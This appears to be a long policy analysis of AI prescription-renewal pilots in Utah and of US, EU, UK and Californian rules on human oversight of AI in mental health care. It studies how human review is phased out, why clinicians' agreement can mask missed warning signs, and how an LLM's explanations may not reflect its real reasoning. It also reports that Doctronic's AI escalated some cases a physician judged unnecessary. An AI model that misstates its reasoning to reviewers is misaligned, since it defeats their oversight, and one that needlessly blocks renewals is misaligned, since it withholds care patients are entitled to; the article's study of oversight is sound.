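People can review everything an AI does at first, then review less as evidence builds that it is reliable. Utah is trying this with repeat prescriptions and has published its rules for withdrawing human review, some of which include exact thresholds.

State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. But Utah has waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the relevant regulator agrees. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for general medicines. In March 2026 it signed another with Legion Health, an online psychiatric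 clinic.

Doctronic's AI began handling renewals in January 2026. Legion's had not started by 2 December, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the company planned to launch by the end of the year. Legion's agreement shows what Utah requires for psychiatric drugs, but the only results so far come from Doctronic.

### What Legion's AI may renew

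Suppose Anna lives in Utah and has been well for a year on sertraline, a common antidepressant that her doctor prescribed for depression. Her prescription is about to run out. She could ask Legion's AI to renew it for about $19 a month, according to Fox News. Legion would have to tell her that she was dealing with an AI, and she would have to opt in.

The AI could only continue the same drug at the same dose. Anna would not qualify if her dose had changed recently. Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026) reports that patients who have been in hospital for psychiatric care in the past 12 months are also excluded. Anna would also have to see a healthcare provider after a set number of renewals or a set period.

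TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes the list of permitted drugs. It includes widely used antidepressants, such as fluoxetine, sertraline and venlafaxine, as well as buspirone and hydroxyzine, which treat anxiety. The agreement excludes:

- controlled substances, benzodiazepines and sleeping pills
- antipsychotics, including clozapine
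- lithium and valproate, which stabilise mood
- any medicine that needs a new laboratory test or heart tracing before a safe renewal

These exclusions remove a lot of danger before the conversation with the AI starts. Lithium, for example, can become toxic at blood levels only slightly above the effective ones, so patients taking it need blood tests, which a conversation cannot replace.

### When the AI must stop

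The chatbot would ask Anna about her symptoms, side effects and warning signs such as suicidal thoughts. It must pass her case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm, signs of mania, a change related to pregnancy, severe side effects or worsening symptoms. The renewal also stops if her identity or prescription details don't match. Anna can ask for a person at any point, and the pharmacist can refer her case to one.

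Pregnancy is on the list, so the AI should catch the kind of fact that Anna's first app never asked about. But detecting most of the other signs depends on what she reports and how well the AI interprets it. Someone in the early stages of mania may feel unusually well and not report a problem.

The time limit for urgent cases is also long. TechRepublic reports that they should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours, which is three working days if a business day lasts eight hours. Once there, a case may still wait for someone to read it. A patient with suicidal thoughts would need help much sooner.

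### How review decreases

The Legion and Doctronic agreements both reduce human review in three phases. The Utah Department of Commerce summarises the Legion agreement. The Doctronic terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title.

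| Phase | Legion | Doctronic, as first agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review before effect | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | First 250 patients, with no required percentage |
| 2. Review after the fact | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Next 1,000 patients, with no required percentage |
| 3. Sampling | Random samples every month, and audits after incidents | 5–10% of renewals every month, plus quarterly and yearly reviews |

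In phase 1, a clinician checks each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In phase 2, the AI can send the prescription itself, and a clinician checks it soon afterwards. In phase 3, most renewals would be autonomous, because nobody at the company would look at a case unless it was sampled for review or something went wrong. The pharmacist would still see the prescription, though not necessarily the patient's answers.

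A late check is less dangerous for a renewal than for a new drug. Anna would already have been taking sertraline for a year, so a reviewer who found a problem a day later could usually phone her before it did much harm. Refusing a renewal is also risky, since stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. Reviewing renewals after the AI issues them is therefore a sensible second step, though it is harder to say whether 250 cases are enough to justify it.

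### What happened in the Doctronic pilot

Doctronic's AI first confirms the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. It then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, a clinician takes over. Otherwise, the AI interviews the patient about eight matters:

1. the exact drug and dose
2. the condition it treats
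3. whether it is working
4. side effects
5. other medicines and supplements
6. recent medical events and laboratory tests
7. allergies
8. symptoms of the condition

Doctronic's pilot covers general medicine, but its drug list includes at least a dozen drugs for depression or anxiety, including sertraline, so Anna could have used Doctronic's AI long before Legion's was available. Doctronic's agreement has fewer safeguards specific to psychiatry. Legion's agreement lists suicidal thoughts, mania and pregnancy as triggers for escalation, while Doctronic's uses the broader triggers of clinical complexity, conflicting information and possible complications from the medicine.

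Utah published results for the first five months in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. In terms of 100 requests, the results look like this:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
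|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, because the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate (28) | 19 | 9, because the AI was too cautious |

So if the AI had been working alone, about six in every 100 requests would have gone to the pharmacy even though a physician wanted more information first, such as a lab test result. Those patients would not necessarily have been harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the disagreements reported up to then carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

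These results are limited because the sample was small and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has since started an independent review.

Doctronic would have failed Legion's test by a wide margin. If physicians disagree with 9% of renewals, 250 renewals produce about 22 disagreements, and Legion is allowed no more than four. Counting escalations as well lowers overall agreement to about 85%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Doctronic, because missing laboratory results caused some of its disagreements and Legion is not allowed to renew drugs that need new tests. Still, a company could easily fall short of 98% agreement without having a dangerous product.

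Utah has also tightened the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to phase 2, and the state must approve the move. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients could have been mostly people with high blood pressure. If only 25 of them had been taking antidepressants, the AI could have begun renewing antidepressants without prior review on very little evidence. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of drugs. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to make a new decision for it to continue.

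### What the thresholds can detect

Legion's thresholds allow at most four disagreements in 250 cases (agreement above 98%) and nine in 1,000 (agreement above 99%). A small number of cases can make an AI look better or worse than it is. The table shows how likely an AI would be to pass each phase, depending on how often clinicians would disagree with it in the long run and assuming that the cases are independent.

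| Long-run disagreement | Chance of passing phase 1 | Chance of passing phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

Phase 1 is a rather weak filter. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3%, well above the limit, would pass about one time in eight. At 2%, it would pass almost half the time, or 68% of the time if the company could retry once after a failure. Phase 2 separates good systems from mediocre ones much better, but by then the prescriptions have already gone out.

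The thresholds also count all disagreements equally. A case where the clinician would have preferred a 60-day renewal to a 90-day one could count the same as a case where the clinician noticed suicidal thoughts that the AI had missed. This matters because most people who qualify for the pilot will be well, so few requests will test whether the AI recognises danger.

Suppose that one request in 100 comes from someone with a serious warning sign, and that the AI misses every one of these but handles all other requests perfectly, while clinicians catch every miss. On average, 250 requests would include two or three such patients, so the AI would still have an 89% chance of passing phase 1 and about a 41% chance of passing both phases. An AI that missed every serious warning sign could therefore end up working with only monthly checks.

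A single agreement rate can't prevent this. Utah could add a separate rule that even one serious error stops the AI from moving to the next phase until the company has explained and fixed it. In this example, the AI would then have about an 8% chance of getting through phase 1.

### What no serious errors would prove

Even if clinicians found no serious errors, the true rate might not be zero. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three estimates how high it could be. If an event has not happened in *n* independent cases, its true rate is probably below 3 divided by *n*.

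If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that one case has no serious error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* cases have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible rate is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
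|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate could be much lower. But 1,250 clean cases would not rule out 240 serious errors in every 100,000 renewals. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, Legion would need about 30,000 clean cases, 24 times as many as the first two phases provide.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 1,250 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 0.48%, twice as high as if they noticed them all. If the company changes the model after phase 1, the earlier cases may be weak evidence of how the new version performs.

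Monthly sampling would take a long time to fill this gap. Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes serious errors in 0.24% of them, about two or three a month. If clinicians check 5–10% of renewals, as in the Doctronic agreement, their sample will include one of these errors about every four to eight months. Complaints, pharmacists' reports and hospital records would probably reveal some errors sooner, but sampling could still show that the AI had become much worse overall.

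The number of cases reviewed before AI acts alone should depend on how much harm an undetected error could do. For psychiatric drugs, 250 cases seems too few to let renewals take effect without prior review. Starting with 250 is still defensible, because physicians make mistakes with renewals too, and requiring 30,000 perfect cases before any reduction in review could prevent a useful system from ever operating.

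### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose Anna tells the AI her mood is excellent and she has no side effects. She feels wonderful and sees no problem, so she doesn't mention that she has slept three hours a night for a week and has started spending heavily. The AI reports that she is stable and recommends renewal, and a clinician who reads the report agrees. Yet Anna may be developing mania, which antidepressants can make worse. Her case would still count as a success in the pilot and in any statistic based on agreement between the AI and clinicians.

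The clinician can't catch what the AI never collected, just as the nurse couldn't when she had only the app's conversation. TechTarget reports that physicians in the Doctronic pilot judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so their 91% agreement doesn't show that the interviews found what mattered. The photograph of the bottle and the Surescripts check provide independent information, but only about the prescription, so they can show that Anna takes 50 milligrams of sertraline but not how she has been sleeping.

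Access to her medical record would help more, because it could show an earlier manic episode, though not one that began last week. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic's AI should need access to the records of the patient's regular provider, and weighed the benefits against the fact that clinicians often renew prescriptions with little information. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical board, later listed better requirements for records and continuity of care among its improvements to the pilot.

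The same presentation reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. The state treats this as good news, and it is fair to judge an AI by the standard that physicians meet. But if two physicians agree on only about nine cases in ten, Legion's threshold of more than 98% would require them to agree with the AI far more often than with each other. Legion's simpler cases might explain such a high rate, but so might automation bias, with clinicians approving whatever the AI recommends. Legion also has a reason to prefer agreeable reviewers, because it cannot move to the next phase until the rate is high enough.

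Two more tests would give better evidence. First, a clinician who has not seen the AI's recommendation could phone a random sample of patients, with their records open, and decide separately. At 15 minutes each, 100 calls would take 25 hours. Second, actors or software could pose as patients with warning signs, so the AI would face hundreds of dangerous cases instead of two or three. By the rule of three, an AI that missed none of 300 such cases would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. Invented patients are easier to interpret than real ones, so the second test could not replace the first.

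### The medical board asks for a suspension

Utah's medical board advises the state on licensing doctors. In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned about the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every prescription renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone should check for side effects and interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient can stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. The board recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately.

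The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. It said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the AI asks about the issues the board raised. The state could also change or cancel the pilot at any time.

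That was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but not to the board's broader objection, which applies mainly to phases 2 and 3, when the physician's decision comes late or not at all. The board's description of ordinary practice is somewhat idealised. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical interaction with the patient. An AI that asks eight sets of questions might be more thorough than a busy physician approving a list of requests, although the physician may know the patient.

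Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The board now has a working group that discusses proposed pilots with the state before approval, so its complaint that it wasn't consulted seems to have had some effect.

### Would it improve access to care?

Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, doubts that Legion's pilot will do much for people who can't get care. Patients must already be stable and have a prescription, so the pilot excludes anyone still looking for a first appointment. He also worries that patients may fail to recognise side effects, answer inaccurately or say whatever will get them a renewal.

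Utah argues that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and that automating simple renewals leaves clinicians more time for other patients. This is plausible, but the time savings would come late because a clinician still has to review each of the first 1,250 cases. In its update on the Doctronic pilot, Utah acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though some users had told the state they liked the immediate answers, the availability at night and the choice of languages.

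Kious's point about patients' answers is harder to dismiss, although it also applies to human prescribers, who depend on what patients tell them. A clinician who notices that Anna is talking unusually fast can ask about her sleep, whereas a chatbot gets much less information from short typed answers. Someone who has paid for a quick renewal and knows that certain answers will delay it also has a reason to leave things out.

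### Who is responsible for a mistake?

In a commentary on the Doctronic pilot, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about the company's accountability if an AI error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", where a vendor significantly changes an AI system after its adoption, with less scrutiny than the original received.

Utah's rules on compensation are fairly strong. Patients keep their right to sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own funds, and they may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. Every prescription is also issued under a physician's name and licence.

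That name may provide less protection than it seems to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company keeps to the contract. Under the same agreement, the licensing division will not discipline the company's clinicians merely for relying on the AI when they are the named prescriber, as long as they don't deal directly with the patient. In phase 3, then, the physician named on Anna's prescription might never have heard of her and would not be disciplined for that, so the review would be nominal at most.

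The state has responded to some of these criticisms by starting outside checks of Doctronic's data and updating the company's terms to clarify liability. The state's presentation also lists Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. Scope creep remains a risk because the product each agreement covers can change. Any change to the approved proposal needs written permission, but a new version of a language model can behave differently even if the proposal stays the same.

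### The pilots approved in October 2026

In early October, Utah approved three more AI pilots, for prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The pilots could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

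| Company | What the AI may do | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew general medicines, including antidepressants | Three phases, with 250 prescriptions per group of medicines in the first |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric medicines | Three phases, with thresholds of 98% and 99% |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | Physician approval first, then direct renewal if it meets its benchmarks |
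| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe approved skin treatments | Three stages of physician review |
| Expect Fitness | Assess symptoms after childbirth and provide exercises | Clinician supervision at first |

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's pilot is the first of these to let an AI write a new prescription. The state considers starting a treatment riskier than renewing one, which is generally right. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, renewing an antidepressant may need more review than a first prescription for acne. A patient can see that a cream isn't working and stop using it, while someone who is becoming manic or suicidal may not recognise the problem or may hide it.

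The physical therapy pilot looks even less risky, but all its users have recently given birth, and one of them could be in the same situation as Anna when she first opened her app. If she mentions that she feels low and enjoys nothing, the AI will need to pass her to a person as quickly as it would if she asked to renew an antidepressant.

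## When does the law treat software as making the decision?

Utah could tell Legion how many renewals a clinician must check because the two had signed an agreement about one product. Most AI in mental health care is not covered by such an agreement, so companies must work out which general laws apply. Several of these laws distinguish software that informs a decision from software that makes it, but their criteria differ.

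Medical device regulators look at the product and what its maker intends it to do, usually before anyone uses it. Data protection law focuses more on a particular decision about a person, and whether a human took a real part in it. A company could therefore satisfy device law with a carefully designed report and still break data protection law if its staff approve the report without reading it.

### What the maker intends

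In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A disclaimer doesn't settle the question, because the FDA can also consider the product's design and distribution. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, a policy called enforcement discretion. In slides for its advisers, the FDA (2025) gave one mental health example for each level:

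| Status | What the app does |
|---|---|
| Not a device | Gives daily motivational tips to reduce stress |
| Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules | Offers people diagnosed with anxiety a coping "Skill of the Day" |
| Device that the FDA regulates | Provides computerised behavioural therapy alongside treatment that a clinician supervises |

Few products had reached the third level by November 2025. The FDA said it had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. Most required a prescription.

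Intended use can be a poor guide to actual use. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that people regularly use language models as mental health tools however they are labeled, and that many developers call their products wellness or companionship tools to avoid the device rules. The intended-use test is still practical, because a regulator can examine a company's claims before a product goes on sale but can't foresee what every user will ask. If actual use alone decided the matter, a general chatbot might become a medical device as soon as someone asked it about a symptom.

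### Advice that a clinician can check

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the most important condition, and CITI Program, a training provider, explains the others. In plain terms, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
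2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that the maker does not intend them to "rely primarily" on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The fourth criterion depends on whether the maker intends AI to be the primary source for a decision, not on whether a clinician uses it that way. Suppose a program shows Anna's doctor which of her answers led to "mild depression". It could qualify for the exemption even if the doctor has only six minutes and accepts the label without looking at the answers. The exemption encourages makers to let clinicians check the output, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does.

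A language model makes this harder because it can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it produced its answer. A clinician who reviews that explanation may not be reviewing the real basis for the advice.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced a 2022 version in January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the disclosures the 2022 version seemed to require were virtually impossible to make. Critics had also complained that the FDA was adding conditions Congress had not written.

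JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that software for time-critical decisions is still a device under the looser guidance. The FDA is concerned about automation bias in clinicians who are short of time. It would therefore probably regulate a program that warns of an immediate suicide risk, but might not regulate one that compares antidepressants for a routine appointment.

Software that advises patients can't use the exemption, because the third criterion requires the advice to be for a health professional. This makes some sense, since Anna's doctor can compare the advice with her training and Anna's record, whereas Anna may have no way of telling whether the reasons behind "mild" are good. Software could therefore be exempt if it shows an assessment to the doctor but count as a device if it shows the same assessment to Anna.

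### The wellness category

A maker can also avoid device regulation by selling its product for general wellness. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA does not plan to check whether low-risk products intended only for wellness are devices.

Much depends on how the claims are worded. An app may claim to help people manage stress, but not to help treat an anxiety disorder. A middle category covers healthy habits that are widely accepted as useful in a chronic condition. For example, software that tracks sleep, work and exercise may claim that this tracking "may help living well with anxiety".

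If Anna's app only kept a mood diary and promoted relaxation, it would probably qualify as general wellness. But it told her she had "mild depression", which names a condition and its severity. That is hard to describe as general wellness, even if the app store description never mentions diagnosis.

The test for low risk suits gadgets better than chatbots. A product fails if it is invasive, is implanted or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. A chatbot can harm Anna in another way, by persuading her to stay at home when she needs a doctor. The FDA could count that as a safety risk, and it advises makers to consider whether the agency already regulates similar products, as it does with computerised therapy. But none of the guidance's nine worked examples is a chatbot, so makers have a lot of room for interpretation. Gonzalez and Newberger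 point out that neither of the January documents specifically mentions AI, and that the FDA issued both without asking for public comment.

One rule could discourage useful advice. A wellness product is allowed to tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful, provided it does not name a disease or call their result abnormal. The rule appears in a passage about body sensors, so it may not apply to chatbots. If it does, an app could keep its wellness status if it vaguely suggested a check-up, but lose it if it told Anna that she might have postpartum depression and should see a doctor this week.

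### The therapy device put to the FDA's advisers

These rules left open what the FDA should require from a chatbot whose maker openly says that it treats depression. The agency put this question to its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025, using the four versions of its imaginary therapy program. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a starting point in which a clinician has diagnosed a patient with major depression. The patient keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software, so the clinician prescribes the program for use alone at home.

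The committee thought a prescription version of the app could give people earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. But it wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient thoroughly first, including for physical illnesses and substance use that can cause psychiatric symptoms. The patient and clinician should also agree in advance on what to do if symptoms get worse, and the app could have a single button for reaching help.

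This arrangement puts most of the human control before the first conversation, so the software would start with a diagnosis based on independent information. The committee wanted the prescriber to be able to see how the patient was using the program after that, but did not ask for someone to approve each reply.

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members also wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, few exclusions, and a count of the dangerous situations that the software missed. They said testing should begin under clinicians' supervision and move gradually towards more independence. The Therabot trial would have met only some of these demands, since it had close supervision but compared its users with a waiting list.

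The maker then wants to sell the program without a prescription to people already diagnosed with major depression. The committee considered this significantly riskier and would consider it only for mild depression. The maker would have to show that the program worked as well without supervision as with it, and confirm that each buyer had the diagnosis.

The transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) shows how hard those conditions would be to meet. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, suggested admitting only people who scored below 10 on a standard depression questionnaire, then questioned whether a self-reported score could guarantee that their depression was mild. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, pointed out that someone else in the family could use the program on the same phone. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist, wanted years of safety data from thousands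 of people, because hundreds of thousands might eventually use it.

Putting a clinician back in charge might not solve these problems. John Torous, another psychiatrist, warned against "tokenism", in which one clinician watches a dashboard covering five million patients.

**Autonomous diagnosis and treatment.** In the next version, the program diagnoses depression in people no clinician has assessed, then treats them. The committee thought this would be much riskier still, because the software would have to rule out other conditions, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. The committee did not believe current systems could do this reliably.

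Joyce Ho, a computer scientist, said she would probably be satisfied if a randomised trial showed that the software could diagnose as well as a human. Several doctors were more doubtful. Goodman said even clinicians find depression difficult to diagnose. He wanted the software to ask about things such as weight changes and thyroid tests, and he would have excluded people with suicidal thoughts. Chevon Rariy, an endocrinologist, said the program should stop working for people it could not diagnose, rather than leaving it to them to stop using it.

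As in the Utah pilots, clinicians' agreement with the software would mean little if they saw only what the software had collected. A fairer trial would let them interview patients, look at their records and order tests.

The last version diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness. The committee judged it the riskiest because each added condition creates more ways to confuse one illness with another. It wanted several layers of assessment, long-term research and validated biological or behavioural measurements. Clarkson raised a wider concern that affluent patients would see clinicians while people with less money got bots.

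The committee was even stricter about use by anyone aged 21 or under. It could accept a prescribed device if there were continuous clinical oversight and large trials in young people, but it was strongly uncomfortable with over-the-counter or autonomous use.

The committee only advises the FDA, so none of these conditions is binding. But its advice shows where members thought the legal risk should rise. The versions differed in how much a clinician had established before the conversation began.

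### What the FDA has authorised since

The FDA still hasn't authorised anything like the hypothetical device. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, found that none of the 1,614 products on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices in late September was a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen's page belongs to a company that sells a mental health app, and Moen wrongly says that the FDA had done nothing public since the meeting, but MedTech Dive also reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. On 30 July 2026, the FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but it is not conversational AI.

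The agency has instead started a pilot, called TEMPO, that lets some companies treat patients before getting authorisation. According to Mondaq's *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins* (2026), the FDA plans to choose about 40 manufacturers, up to 10 of them in behavioural health, which includes depression and anxiety. The companies provide care through ACCESS, Medicare's payment pilot for long-term conditions. They can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and rules on investigational devices and informed consent. In return, they must collect data from real use, share it with the FDA and later apply for authorisation.

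The FDA (2026) announced its first participant on 22 July. In August, Limbic, the company behind the NHS intake chatbot, said the agency had selected Unpacked, Limbic's new service for Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. In Unpacked, an AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy in scheduled phone calls. Limbic says clinicians review each patient's progress and the content of sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take over. The rollout was due to begin on 27 August.

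If it works as the company describes, Unpacked would therefore be closer to the supervised version of the hypothetical device than to the autonomous ones. The announcement does not give the number of patients per clinician, which would help show whether the reviews are real. Selection for TEMPO also doesn't mean that the FDA has found the service safe or effective, since the pilot is meant to determine that.

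A broader policy is still some way off. In August the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes assessing risk along two axes and testing software's competence in a way loosely inspired by how doctors train. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in it for the public. The FDA (2026) is accepting comments until 19 October. The paper changes no rules, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses.

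### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

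This comes close to defining human control, but it doesn't require someone to approve every output. An organisation could comply by having enough staff to monitor the AI and intervene. It also doesn't apply to all AI.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale. Under EU device law, this generally includes software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A system can also be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, assessing risk for health insurance or triaging emergency patients.

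Article 6(3) makes an exception to this list. A system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
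- it prepares material for an assessment

For example, the exception could cover software that sorts Anna's documents for a public health office. It never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, so software that scores how badly she needs therapy could not qualify. The exception also doesn't apply to products that are high-risk because they are medical devices.

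The EU phrase "materially influence" covers more cases than the American phrase "rely primarily". A clinician could consider a recommendation that might materially influence the outcome without relying primarily on it. AI could therefore count as important under the EU test even when it is one input among several.

This has little practical effect for now. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the start of the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

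### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but using health data in such decisions normally requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

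It seems a company could easily get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

The court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have to answer for the result, because the bank could not explain how the score worked and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

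Suppose an outside company sends Anna's insurer a severity score, and an employee refuses therapy almost every time the score is low. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score could count as the decision even though a person signs the refusal. The ruling extends the law from cases where AI is the only input to some where it is the main source of information.

The court didn't say how strong the influence has to be, and its ruling concerned contracts, not medical judgement. The ruling would be much less likely to cover a doctor who weighs the score against a half-hour interview. The insurer's past cases could show how much influence the score has, especially those where other information contradicted it. If the insurer followed the score in nearly all of those, it would struggle to argue that its employees were deciding for themselves.

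### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act makes automated decisions easier but keeps tighter limits on those that use health data. People have the right to know about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

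The word "meaningful" is clearly meant to rule out nominal review. The review by the nurse who has twenty seconds and sees only "mild depression" would probably fail the test, although the Act sets no minimum time. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, so a score that counts as a decision in Germany might not count as one in England.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions such as providing or denying healthcare services. A business avoids these rules if a human is involved, but that person must:

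- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to change the decision

An insurance employee who sees only Anna's score could fail the second requirement, even after studying it carefully. California's test is therefore the clearest of these on the need for independent information. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027, which includes giving people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. The state's privacy law exempts much of the medical information that health privacy laws already protect, so these rules will probably affect consumer apps more than hospitals.

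### One chatbot under every test

Suppose Anna describes her low mood to a chatbot, and it tells her she doesn't need to see a doctor. She believes it and stays at home. The chatbot's maker sells it as an assistant for everyday tasks, and no clinic or insurer is involved.

| Test | Does it reach the chatbot? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| US: is it a medical device? | Probably not, because the maker does not sell it for diagnosis or treatment | Claims or design features that show a medical purpose |
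| US: is it exempt decision support? | No, because it advises a patient | A version for clinicians that meets all four criteria |
| US: is it a wellness product? | Possibly, though a general assistant may not need the category | Naming or treating a disorder would count against it |
| EU AI Act: does Article 14 require oversight? | Probably not, and not before the postponed dates | A medical purpose, or use in emergency triage |
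| EU AI Act: does Article 6(3) exempt it? | The exception matters only if the chatbot has a listed use | Profiling would rule it out |
| GDPR: is it a solely automated decision? | Probably not, because Anna decides whether to go | A clinic that refuses her an appointment on the chatbot's advice |
| UK: is there meaningful human involvement? | The question does not arise unless an organisation decides something about her | The same refusal, with nobody properly reviewing it |
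| California: does the technology replace human decision-making? | Probably not, because advice alone does not deny her care | A business that uses the output to deny her a service |

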